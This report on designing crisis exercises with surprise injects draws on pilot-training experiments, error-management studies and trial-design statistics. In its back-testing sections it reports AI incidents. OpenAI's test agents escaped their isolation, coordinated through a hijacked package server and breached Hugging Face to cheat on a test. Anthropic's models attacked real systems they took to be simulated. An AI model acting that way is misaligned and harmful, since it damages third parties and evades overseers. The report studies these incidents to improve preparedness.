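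The government has followed up on Pegasus faster than it did on Cygnus. It used early findings from the exercise in a 2026 strategy that replaces the 2011 influenza strategy. In the new strategy, the government promises a draft law covering all kinds of pandemic, larger stocks of laboratory supplies, and services for mass testing and contact tracing, according to National Health Executive. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* reports that about £1 billion of investment in health protection supports the plans. These measures respond to failures during COVID-19 at least as much as to anything learned in Pegasus, so they are weak evidence that the exercise changed policy.

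The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* promises the full report on Pegasus for winter 2026, more than a year after the last of the exercise's three main days. Hallett had asked for it within three months. The government could point to a fourth phase, on recovery, planned for summer 2026, but a council that needed the lessons from September 2025 has still had to wait. The wait matters because the weakness that Cygnus found was real. In March 2026 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) concluded in its third report that British healthcare had come "close to collapse" in the pandemic.

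WHO's Exercise Polaris series changes the disease each time. In April 2025, more than 350 experts responded to "mammothpox", an invented relative of smallpox, according to The Independent's *WHO tests the world's pandemic response with fictional 'mammothpox' outbreak*. Polaris II, a year later, used a fictional bacterium, according to EMPHNET's *Practicing today for tomorrow's emergencies*. An invented disease preserves some surprise even if players know the exercise is coming, because they can't look up its death rate or find an existing plan for it. Changing from a virus to a bacterium also tests whether a country's plan depends on a vaccine when the right response might be antibiotics.

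In the Polaris II exercise, more than 600 experts from 26 countries and areas worked on a simulated outbreak that had already crossed borders and led WHO to declare an international emergency. Their main task, according to WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026), was to find where countries lacked staff and match them with help from elsewhere. Participants praised the exercise and named gaps. In PAHO's *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity* (2026), for example, a Paraguayan official called for earlier public warnings and said these would require political will and steady funding. Both sources are organisers' press releases, so the praise is weak evidence, but the gaps are specific enough to check later.

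WHO has also made the exercises part of a permanent programme, HorizonX, with a global launch planned for 7 December 2026. It says Polaris II built on countries' recommendations from the first exercise, and it has promised an after-action report with further recommendations for each country. The next Polaris exercise could show whether Paraguay's warnings now go out earlier. In the UK, successive exercises between 2003 and 2016 exposed the same gaps in testing, isolation and hospital capacity, and the organisers recorded them as new lessons each time.

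## Experiments on training people for the unexpected

Nobody knows how South Korea's specialists would have handled COVID-19 without their December rehearsal. Researchers can answer that kind of question in experiments by training two groups differently, surprising both with the same problem and comparing how they cope. Many of these experiments use flight simulators, where pilots can crash without getting hurt.

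### Emergencies that arrive on schedule

Airline pilots regularly rehearse emergencies, often knowing exactly which one is coming. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested whether skills learned this way carry over to emergencies that don't unfold as rehearsed. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes the experiment, which put eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. All eighteen responded correctly to emergencies presented as they had been in training, but the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came up in unfamiliar circumstances.

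The pilots had just shown that they knew the right responses, so they probably had trouble recognising when to use them. Geven's explanation was that routine drills don't require pilots to work out what is wrong. The press release doesn't include the number of errors, so the size of the effect is unclear from it. The result is a reason to distrust predictable drills, but the researchers didn't train anyone, so it doesn't prove that surprising drills work better.

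An eye-tracking experiment suggests that people who don't expect a problem can misdiagnose it or fail to notice it. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes how pilots responded to a stall, in which the wings lose lift and the pilot has to lower the nose. When they expected the stall, all of them lowered the nose and none reduced power. When they didn't expect it, some wrongly reduced power. These pilots had looked at their flight instruments for longer than the others, so they may have noticed a problem but misdiagnosed it. Others never lowered the nose. They had spent less time looking at the instruments for altitude and rate of climb, and may not have realised that anything was wrong.

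Annemarie Landman, a Dutch researcher who had also compared expected and unexpected stalls, told PsyPost (2018) that it was still unclear how to train pilots for surprise. She didn't know, for example, whether instructors needed to surprise or stress pilots during practice.

### Half an hour of varied practice

Landman and her colleagues then ran the experiment most directly relevant to surprise injects. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft that most of them did not know well. They practised handling engine power loss and rudder failure. Each pilot flew fourteen short runs, about half an hour in total.

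Before each set of runs, the researchers told ten of the pilots what would fail and how to respond. These pilots repeated one kind of problem several times before moving on to the next. The other ten practised the same failures in a mixed order, and the timing of the failure and the side it affected kept changing. Before a new problem, they knew only that something would go wrong. After their first attempt, the researchers told them what had failed and what they could do about it, and the pilots then tried a variation.

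In the test, every pilot took off from a different airport. The right engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. With one engine pulling harder than the other, this aircraft rolls to one side, and below about 80 knots the controls can't stop the roll. A pilot who slowed down for a normal landing and then added power would therefore make the roll worse. Nobody had practised landing in this condition, so the pilots had to work out for themselves that they should come in fast, or steeply with little power.

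Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. If the type of practice had made no difference, randomly dividing the same twenty pilots would produce a gap this large only about once in 180 tries. PsyPost (2018) reported that the varied group also used throttle and airspeed more effectively. When speed fell to 80 knots, the varied group had the good engine at 19% of full power on average, compared with 56% in the predictable group, a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations.

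These effects are large, but twenty pilots are too few to measure them precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in successful landings runs from about 27 to 87 percentage points. The assignment also wasn't fully random, because the researchers moved three of the more experienced pilots into the predictable group to balance the groups. If anything, that would have helped the predictable group.

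The experiment leaves Landman's earlier question open, because the varied group's practice was both more surprising and more diverse. Pilots might have done just as well if the researchers had announced the varied problems beforehand. The answer would help organisers of AI exercises, since varying a problem is often easier than keeping it secret.

### A surprise unlike the practice

Before the main test, the same pilots faced a fault unrelated to their practice. Their airspeed indicator began to show a falling speed while the aircraft was flying normally. Pilots with varied practice took an average of 118 seconds to identify the problem, and pilots with predictable practice took 136. Chance could easily explain that gap (p = 0.26). The two groups also rated the fault about equally surprising and hard to understand.

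So the varied practice seems to have taught pilots a great deal about flying with uneven thrust, but it may have taught them nothing about coping with surprise in general. However, the 18-second gap favoured varied practice by about half a standard deviation, and an experiment this small could easily miss a moderate general benefit.

Organisers of crisis exercises often hope that one unusual event will prepare people for a different one. In an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, Martin, whose doctoral thesis dealt with startled pilots, treats this as an assumption that researchers have yet to validate. But he thinks that pilots who face unusual emergencies in a simulator are likely to develop general strategies as well as specific ones.

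A larger experiment offers some support. Gillen (2016), in *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot Reactions*, tested 40 two-person crews who volunteered from a US airline. Every second crew received extra training, which the Flight Safety Foundation describes as a briefing and one hour of simulator practice. Each crew then faced one of two emergencies: having to abandon a landing at low altitude with little fuel left, or losing air data, which includes airspeed, at high altitude and then hearing an engine fire bell. The trained crews had practised other scenarios, yet they flew significantly better than the untrained crews.

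The untrained crews received no extra practice, so an hour of ordinary drills might have helped them too. The briefing also covered the correct pitch and power settings for an unusual event and the need to watch time and fuel, which was useful in these tests. Gillen's result is a good reason to give pilots this training, but it doesn't show how much the unfamiliar scenarios contributed.

Another approach is to teach people a routine to use when they are surprised. In *Startle Effect Management*, a study for the European aviation safety agency, Field, Boland and colleagues worked with the airline KLM on a simple technique that crews could use after any unexpected event and a training session to teach it. A general routine could be easier to transfer to a ministry than knowledge of engines, if people remember to use it.

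Reviewers who recommend varied training rely mostly on a few experiments. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* supports variable, unexpected simulator scenarios, citing Landman's group. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) wrote *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They concluded that it was not possible to pool the results of many studies in a formal meta-analysis. They also argued that airlines can't train pilots for every event and that crews need flexible problem-solving.

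### Breaking a team's routine

Crisis response depends on teamwork, and teams can fail even when every member is competent. *Training adaptive teams* (Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen, 2010) compared three ways of preparing 26 teams to operate a simulated drone from the ground. In procedural training, a team followed one fixed way of coordinating. In cross-training, members learned one another's jobs. In perturbation training, the researchers disrupted the team's usual pattern of communication, which forced members to find other ways of working together. In ASU News' *Article on training adaptive teams earns professors, postdoc national recognition*, Cooke described these disruptions as roadblocks, such as a system or communications breakdown.

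Each team flew nine missions, three of which tested how well it adapted to something new. Teams with perturbation training did significantly better than the others in two of those three. Cross-trained teams had the highest average score in the other and learned more about how their team worked. The procedural teams adapted least well.

The abstract reports no effect sizes. The 26 teams were split across three conditions, so each average came from only eight or nine teams, and a different condition did best in one of the three tests. These results do not establish that perturbation training is clearly superior. But its benefits seem to have lasted. In what appears to be an earlier report on the same experiment, Gorman, Cooke and colleagues (2007) retested three-person teams eight to eleven weeks after training, whereas Landman's pilots took their test in the same session as their practice.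 The perturbation teams performed better under a high workload, while the teams trained with a rigid procedure did worse in one of the later missions.

Most injects in a tabletop exercise change the story, but a perturbation changes who has to talk to whom. In the ministry's exercise on the stolen AI model, the control team could announce that the press officer's contact at the company has stopped answering the phone, so the officials would have to find another way to get the same information. If the next disruption removed the senior official for twenty minutes, the others would have to work out who can approve a statement. Neither inject needs a plot twist or a theory about how AI agents behave.

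*Team coordination dynamics* (2010) reports that mixed teams, whose members had no long history of working together, adapted better to roadblocks than established teams did. Replacing the usual official with a deputy in an exercise might therefore be useful practice for the whole group as well as the deputy.

Training without surprises can also improve teams. *An Evaluation of Generic Teamwork Skills Training with Action Teams* tested 65 four-person teams on a command-and-control simulator. Members who had received general teamwork training were better at planning, solving problems together and communicating. An organiser with only one morning available should at least consider whether officials need this training more than another crisis exercise.

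### Learning from mistakes

Much more evidence comes from error management training, in which people explore a task with little guidance. Trainers encourage them to make mistakes and learn from them, with statements like "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" In a typical experiment, one group learns a computer program this way while another follows step-by-step instructions.

*Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, a 2008 meta-analysis by Keith and Frese, combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. It reports the difference between groups as Cohen's *d*, the gap between their averages in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.80 means the average person in the higher-scoring group outscores 79% of the other group.

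| Type of task | Advantage of error management training (*d*) | Share of the comparison group that the average trainee outscored |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 studies | 0.44 | 67% |
| Tasks after training that resembled the practice | 0.20 | 58% |
| Tasks after training that needed a new solution | 0.80 | 79% |

The advantage of error management training was four times as large on new tasks as on familiar ones, and there was no reliable advantage during the training itself. *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, the dissertation behind the meta-analysis, includes an experiment with 110 students learning a computer program. Students whose training steered them away from errors did better during practice, but those who had made mistakes did better later on unfamiliar tasks.

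An organiser who judges an exercise by how smoothly it runs could therefore choose the worse design. The ministry's officials who flounder when the stolen model appears online may be learning more than a group that calmly follows a checklist.

Selective publication probably doesn't fully explain Keith and Frese's result, since 11 of the 24 studies were unpublished. But the figures for familiar and new tasks mostly come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways. When a study included tasks of varying difficulty, Keith and Frese counted only the hardest, which may have favoured error management. Twenty-one of the studies taught people to use software or search databases, the other three used a decision-making task on a computer, and none involved a government crisis.

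People may also need clear feedback to learn from their mistakes. Someone who inserts a table into a document can see at once whether it worked, but someone searching a database may not know that the best results are missing. The studies with clear feedback had an average *d* of 0.56, while those with unclear feedback had no reliable advantage. The difference between the two sets fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08), so it is only suggestive.

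In two studies in the meta-analysis, error management training did worse than the alternative, and their tasks were closer to policy work than learning a word processor is. In a study of electronic searching, people given step-by-step instructions did about three-quarters of a standard deviation better than those given error management training. In a study of decision-making, people told to avoid errors did better by half a standard deviation. Officials in an AI crisis also have to search for information and make decisions without clear feedback, so organisers shouldn't assume that the average benefit applies to them.

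The closest parallel to a tabletop exercise is a study of firefighters by Joung and colleagues. Keith and Frese describe it but left it out of their calculation because the trainees didn't make the errors themselves. The firefighters worked through written scenarios based on real fires. One group's scenarios included mistakes by the officer in charge, such as underestimating the resources needed, while the other group read success stories. When both groups later read new scenarios, those who had studied the mistakes identified more of the problems. This suggests that people can learn to spot problems through discussion, without a simulator. However, the study measured only whether the firefighters could spot errors on paper, which is easier than avoiding them at a real fire.

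### What participants say they learned

Organisers of tabletop exercises often rely on feedback from participants. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, describe 25 exercises with 743 trainees, most of them undergraduates. Their software delivers injects at set times or when a team reaches a milestone. They drew their lessons from questionnaires that trainees filled in afterwards and from discussions among eight instructors, and reported that students were more engaged and collaborated more. Such feedback can show organisers which parts of an exercise students liked or found confusing, but not whether the students would handle a real phishing attack better than classmates who had attended a lecture.

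Other recent evaluations of cyber exercises have similar limits. Vykopal and colleagues cite six ransomware exercises for 90 decision-makers, who found them valuable but too short. Another exercise, on negotiating with ransomware criminals, had five participants. In *AgentBnB*, Anwar and Liu (2025) tested an online version of a cybersecurity card game in which AI systems play the learner's teammates. Four graduate students said they would be more likely to use it than the physical cards. They also took a knowledge quiz, but it was so easy that scores were close to the maximum, leaving little room to show improvement.

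The public evidence on AI governance exercises is no stronger. RAND's report on Robot Insurgency doesn't test whether players improved, and the survey for the wargaming software Snow Globe reached at most six people.

In Landman's experiment, nine pilots from one group landed on the runway and only two from the other, but the two groups had rated their training almost equally. After practice, the pilots scored how interesting and enjoyable it had been. The varied group's average was 44.7 out of 49 and the predictable group's was 43.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An organiser who saw only these questionnaires would have wrongly concluded that the two kinds of practice were equally good.

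Participants' ratings can be informative. After the test, pilots in the varied group said they had found the engine and rudder failures easier to understand, which matched their better flying. But they had already tried to solve a new problem and could judge how it had gone. An official who fills in a form at noon, after a morning exercise about the stolen model, has had no such test. She may feel more confident because she learned something, or because the facilitator was encouraging and the crisis is over.

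### Why variety might help

Psychologists often describe surprise as a failure of a "frame", the explanation a person is using to make sense of events. To recover, the person has to notice that something doesn't fit, find a better explanation and then act on it. In the hospital whose computers failed for 67 hours, most people kept blaming a broken part even after that explanation had stopped fitting the facts. If the instructor begins a drill by naming the problem, trainees practise only the last step.

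Varied practice restores the earlier steps. When the wind and the side of the failing engine vary, pilots can learn which features matter. When engine and rudder problems come in a mixed order, they can't assume that the last solution will work again. After each attempt, they learn from feedback whether they found the right explanation. Landman told PsyPost that such experience can help pilots "switch" quickly to a new understanding.

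Keith and Frese describe a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan in which people learned three hand movements. Those who practised one movement at a time did better during training, but those who practised all three in random order did better on a later test. This suggests that mixing the order of practice can help even without a crisis, although learning hand movements has little in common with diagnosing a cyberattack.

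The ministry could apply this by replacing its single long scenario with four short ones. Each would open with the same report, that someone is using a company's AI model in an unusual way. In one case an employee has copied the model, in another a criminal has a customer's password, in a third an AI agent is acting on its own, and in the last the company has made an accounting mistake. Two irrelevant details, the company and the time of day, would also change. After each case, the control team would reveal the cause and ask which evidence could have distinguished it from the others. By the third case, the officials might ask for the login records before anyone suggests a culprit.

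If all four cases ended with a rogue agent, the officials would probably learn to blame rogue agents sooner. They would look well prepared in the fourth session, but might then misread a real theft by an employee. None of these experiments repeated the same surprise, since Landman's predictable group always knew what was coming. The conclusion that one repeated surprise teaches one response is therefore an inference, though it fits how badly Casner's pilots coped when a familiar emergency took an unfamiliar form.

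### From pilots to ministers

A pilot who makes a mistake in a simulator sees the aircraft roll within seconds and can try again a minute later. A minister will probably order a nationwide shutdown of data centres at most once in her career, and she may never learn whether it was necessary.

The control team in an exercise can supply some of the missing feedback. Because it chose the culprit, it can truthfully tell officials that an employee stole the model, and it can point out the clue they overlooked. But it doesn't know whether a shutdown would have stopped a real rogue agent. If the facilitator announces that the shutdown worked, the officials learn only what the designer believes. Varied practice therefore suits the parts of a crisis with checkable answers, such as finding out who has access to a system or noticing that two reports contradict each other. It is less suitable for deciding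 how much economic damage to accept to reduce an uncertain danger.

Landman's pilots also got far more practice, meeting fourteen failures in about half an hour of flying. A two-hour RAND session contains one major reveal, so fourteen reveals would take 28 hours, and few ministers will attend even two sessions. The short cases in the ministry's exercise would give people more practice but less time to discuss each case.

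Even the pilots' success depended on a principle that stayed the same from practice to test, since uneven thrust affects an aircraft in the same way at any airport. Nobody knows which principles will hold in a crisis with advanced AI. The need to check a company's account against independent evidence probably will, but others may not. For example, an official might learn from several exercises that cutting off a data centre contains the problem, and could then be badly wrong about an agent that has already copied itself elsewhere. That would be a fundamental surprise, and the unrelated airspeed test gives no firm reason to think that practice with other surprises would prepare her for it.

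Gillen writes that a sudden fright impairs thinking for 30 to 90 seconds, during which a flight crew may have to make critical decisions. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* also found that more severely startled pilots processed information more slowly. Ministers have an advantage over pilots because they usually have longer than 90 seconds to respond to bad news. Their bigger problem is likely to be that they and their advisers settle on a wrong explanation and keep it for days. Extra time doesn't fix that unless somebody questions the explanation.

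For this reason, the people who brief ministers may be better candidates for repeated practice than the ministers themselves. Duty officers and technical analysts deal with smaller incidents throughout the year and often find out what caused them. They could also practise on varied old cases for half an hour every month, learning the true cause each time. If they become better at noticing when a report doesn't fit the accepted story, the minister benefits in a crisis, as long as they are in the room and she listens to them.

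## How to measure whether an inject worked

During a session, organisers can measure whether an inject surprised the players, whether it changed a decision, and how long the players held on to a wrong explanation. An exercise can do well on all three measures without teaching the players anything, so to test for learning, organisers have to bring the same people back and surprise them with a different inject.

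### Measurements during play

In the exercise on the stolen AI model, the officials learn at 10:30 that the model is on a public file-sharing site. At 10:25, the control team could ask each official to write down how likely this development is. Asking about it alone would give it away, so the form should list it with nine others, such as a ransom demand or an arrest. The inject was a surprise if most officials put the likelihood at 4%, but if most put it at 50%, it advanced the story and surprised few of them.

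The same form can ask what each official would advise the minister to do. Everyone answers again straight after the inject, before anyone speaks, so that nobody copies the most senior person. Some people change their minds without news, so the organisers also need a group that fills in the form twice with no inject in between. If 12 of 20 officials change their advice after the inject and 5 of 20 in the other group change theirs without one, the inject explains about 7 of the 12 changes.

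Evaluators need to track participants' decisions as well as their beliefs, because beliefs can change while decisions stay the same. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that an AI model, Claude Mythos 5, had attacked real computer systems during a security test while describing them as simulated. Researchers re-ran the model from points in the recorded test, with stronger evidence that the systems were real. It acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Similarly, an official may say that a rogue agent now seems more likely and then give the same advice as before.

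The control team times how long a wrong explanation lasts by noting when the first clue against it arrives and when participants stop acting on it. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes a tabletop test that would produce suitable records, though it reports no results. At each stage, participants list alternative explanations, state their confidence and say what evidence would change their assessment. If an official writes that a login from abroad would rule out an employee, the control team can supply such a login and easily see whether she changes her mind.

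When organisers measure how long teams take to drop a wrong explanation, they should include the teams that never drop it. Suppose three teams drop it after 10, 15 and 20 minutes, and two keep it to the end. The average for the first three is 15 minutes, but the median for all five is 20, and the fact that two teams in five failed is probably the more important result.

Excitement and satisfaction scores can't replace any of these measurements. An official who predicted the twist may enjoy being right, and a team may enjoy spending an hour arguing about the wrong culprit. Landman's two groups of pilots enjoyed their practice almost equally, but one group then did far better in the test.

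### A trial with a later test

A trial for crisis teams could work like this:

1. The organisers recruit teams of five and randomly assign each to one of three kinds of session. Some teams work through four short cases with four different twists. Others meet the same twist, a runaway AI agent, in all four cases. The rest get four cases with no twist. Every session takes the same time.
2. Six weeks later, every team faces two new cases in random order. One has a twist that no team has practised. In the other, the obvious explanation is correct.
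3. Scorers who don't know how each team trained read the transcripts, after someone else has removed any mention of the earlier session.

Teams in the no-twist group still practise, because if they stayed at home, any advantage for the other teams might come from an extra morning of teamwork rather than from the twist.

Scorers need to measure what teams do. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes exercises to test a warning system for AI companies, with four measures: how long a team takes to triage a report, whether it adopts protective measures, how long an intruder stays in the system, and the quality of what the team discloses. The two durations leave little room for a scorer's opinion. Quality of disclosure needs more judgement, so two people should score it separately.

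A trial needs more teams when scoring is unreliable. If only 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between teams, a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations shrinks to about 0.42 in the scores, and the trial needs about 91 teams in each group instead of 64. Epstein recommends reporting how often a judge contradicts itself and how many rulings each conclusion rests on. Disagreement among his panel of AI judges did not show which rulings were fragile, so scoring a sample of transcripts twice is a better check.

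The case with no twist is there to catch teams that have learned to suspect everything. Suppose the results look like this:

| Training | Found the twist when there was one | Claimed a twist when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Four different twists | 70% | 20% |
| The same twist four times | 80% | 60% |

If one real crisis in ten has a hidden cause, only 13% of alarms from teams trained on one repeated twist would be correct, compared with 28% for teams with varied training. A trial that used only cases with a twist would miss these false alarms and favour repeating the same twist.

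Companies face the same trade-off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a rule that when staff receive one of the most severe alerts about the company's AI models, they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An exercise could test the rule with a mix of real and false alerts, then count the dangerous runs staff let continue and the harmless ones they stopped.

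### How many teams it takes

The number of teams depends on the size of the effect the organisers want to detect. For two groups of equal size, the number in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

As in the error management studies, *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false positive one time in twenty if there is no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if it exists. A medium effect of 0.5 requires 63 teams and a large effect of 0.8 requires 25. Correcting for the fact that the spread is estimated from the data raises these to about 64 and 26.

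With three groups, the trial needs 192 teams to detect a medium effect, or 960 people in teams of five. That assumes the organisers have chosen one main comparison in advance, such as varied twists against a repeated one. To test all three pairs and keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, they need about 85 teams per group. If a quarter of the teams don't return for the later test, the single comparison needs 86 teams per group at the start.

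Published AI series are much smaller. None randomly assigned groups to different injects, but we can calculate what effects each could have detected if its organisers had split the runs into two equal groups.

| Series | Runs | Smallest effect with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | More than 5 standard deviations |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 2.0 |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | 0.9 |
| Trial for a medium effect | 128 | 0.5 |

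Four runs could therefore detect almost nothing, and even 43 would miss most medium effects. But these series had other aims, and a single run is enough to show, for example, that nobody has a plan for shutting down a data centre.

The number of runs matters more than the number of players, because people in the same group hear the same arguments and reach a joint decision. Shenk and colleagues had 119 participants in Viral Uplift but only ten groups, so the sample size for a joint decision is ten. If 30% of the variation in players' individual scores came from the group they were in, the 119 would provide about as much information as 28 people working alone. If whole groups had received different injects, an analyst who treated the players as independent would then find a "significant" effect about a third of the time, even if the injects had none.

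RAND says its centre has run hundreds of simulations, so at least one organisation could run 192 sessions. Getting senior officials to return six weeks later would probably be harder.

### Cheaper designs

Organisers can run several teams at once. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026) describes tabletop exercises in which instructors give every team the same prompts and the teams respond independently. With eight teams of five in a hall, 128 teams would take 16 sessions. Each session should include both kinds of training, in separate rooms, so that a good facilitator or a bad day affects both groups.

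A short test before training also reduces the number of teams needed per group. If teams' scores on it correlate at 0.6 with their later scores, adjusting for them cuts that number from 64 to about 41.

Each team can serve as its own comparison for measuring an inject's immediate effect. The team works through two similar cases in random order, one with a clear report and one with a rumour. If the correlation between teams' two scores is 0.5, 34 teams in total are enough to detect a medium effect. This design doesn't work for lasting effects, because teams carry what they learned in the first case into the second.

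Participants could also read short cases alone. Each person would then be the unit of analysis, and 128 people would be enough for two groups. This would test whether someone notices a clue, but not whether they can persuade the other four members of their team.

### Comparing old injects with later events

Back-testing compares old injects with what later happened. It needs no new players, but it measures foresight, not training. Organisers should list the old scenario's features before studying the event, score each one against the event, and then list the features of the event that the scenario lacked.

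Robot Insurgency is a good candidate. RAND set it in late 2025 and early 2026, and in July 2026 AI agents really did break into other organisations' systems. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws to retrieve hidden answers. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they turned a server for software packages into a message board and shared ways of getting online. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for answers. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nearly all the tasks they discussed on the board were ones no OpenAI model had solved.

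Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 July, and the company added a fourth incident in September.

| | Robot Insurgency | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the attack | Nobody | Nobody ordered attacks on outside systems | Testers ordered attacks on fictional targets |
| Coordination | Agents spread worldwide | Many agents shared information and divided the work | Each model instance worked alone |
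| Harm | 26 deaths, factories seized | Stolen credentials and some private data | Stolen data and credentials, some deleted records |
| Motive | Unknown | Cheating on a test | Completing a test |
| What the victims knew | An attack first, AI agents a week later | AI agents first, their owner later | At least two organisations had noticed nothing |

The scenario was right that agents could attack without orders and that identifying the source would matter, but wrong about the scale of the harm and the order in which people learned the facts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, already attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company didn't know which model the system used and suggested it could be a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, and it said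 so publicly the next day.

In RAND's exercise, the news that AI agents were responsible settled the main question. In July, the same news left open whose agents they were and whether anyone had meant to attack. What RAND's players asked for came closer to this problem than what the script covered. According to Smith and colleagues, the players wanted ways to trace an agent's owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. A back-test should therefore score what players asked for as well as what the designers wrote.

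The result of a back-test can also depend on when it is scored. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet and they seemed to believe the targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were biased in how they read the evidence and reckless in pursuing their tasks. Someone scoring "AI misbehaves" in August might have recorded a miss and changed it a month later.

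### The forced withdrawal of two models

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived by letter at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

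This probably surprised many well-informed people. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that a recent executive order had explicitly barred mandatory government licensing.

Published exercises only partly match the event. In RAND's Two Moonshots, as Girven describes it, an American company asks Washington for support, which is nearly the reverse of what happened. In the European sessions about FlowGPT, players had to consider restricting a model, but they played the government making the decision, not users who had just lost access. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that reactive, slow government policy was a recurring theme in Intelligence Rising. The June order was reactive, since it followed a report that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but it took effect very quickly.

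The government also reversed itself quickly. It allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026), and Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). An exercise that stopped after the withdrawal would have missed the problem of what to do with emergency arrangements that were no longer needed three weeks later.

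### Hits, misses and chance

As with the pandemic exercises, counting only the hits would make the method look better than it is. A fair back-test therefore covers all nine AGI scenarios that RAND had run by October 2025, not just Robot Insurgency. It should also cover all the real incidents, including one that Meta disclosed and one in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests. In the institute's case, testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

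Some matches are too general to count for much. A large cyberattack by an unknown party, with a foreign state suspected, would also fit many ordinary intrusions. The organisers can check for this by scoring the scenario against an unrelated ransomware attack. If it scores nearly as well, it predicted little about AI. Hugging Face wrote that the industry had been forecasting an attack by AI agents, so even a match on that detail may not have been very surprising. Epstein's exercise about the Hugging Face incident matches it closely only because its designers wrote it afterwards.

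An inject can be good even if the event it describes hasn't happened. RAND may still have been right to rehearse a pandemic caused by an AI-made virus, even though none has occurred, since unlikely events usually don't happen.

The misses are more useful for writing the next exercise. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so it had to run GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on its own computers. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders handling a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Robot Insurgency put its players on the National Security Council, so it could hardly have rehearsed that failure. An exercise for a laboratory could rehearse it by giving one junior researcher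 an odd note from the server and timing how long the note takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the tests.

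## Choosing injects when no one can give the odds

Designers can compare an old scenario with real incidents to see what they missed, but they can't use the comparison to decide which of the many possible events to write about next. Because nobody has reliable odds for these events, designers can start from the policy they want to test and look for events that would make it fail, rather than try to pick the most likely one.

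Suppose the ministry has drafted a rule that requires companies to send it a risk report before releasing a powerful AI model. Under the rule, if the model looks capable of serious cyberattacks, the ministry can delay its release for thirteen weeks while the people who defend water plants, hospitals and banks repair the weaknesses the model could exploit.

### What the policy takes for granted

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start with an existing plan and take five steps:

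1. List the assumptions the plan rests on.
2. Pick out those that could fail in the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, which are events that would show an assumption weakening.
4. Define shaping actions, which influence whether the assumption fails.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it does.

In his later book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), Dewar calls an assumption load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it. His example is a first date. Someone who books a restaurant for its seafood may never have thought to ask whether the guest likes fish.

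A plan's most dangerous assumptions are often unstated. When Dewar and colleagues studied a draft Army doctrine, they and its writers agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 stated and 8 unstated. Of the nine examples in their report, they thought only the unstated ones were arguably important. One was that American long-range weapons would work. To argue that a doctrine assumes this, an analyst has to show how much it relies on the weapons and that it includes no discussion of what to do without them. A designer can read the ministry's rule the same way, looking for places where it has no backup plan.

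To find events that could break the assumptions, the RAND team told 16 experts to imagine that they had been asleep for thirty years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before saying what the Army's job now was. The questions showed which changes the experts thought possible and important, without anyone having to estimate odds. For an AI exercise, two years would be enough, and an official might ask whether anyone can now download a model as good as the best commercial one, or whether companies still run their own safety tests. People from outside the ministry should take part because they are less likely to share its assumptions.

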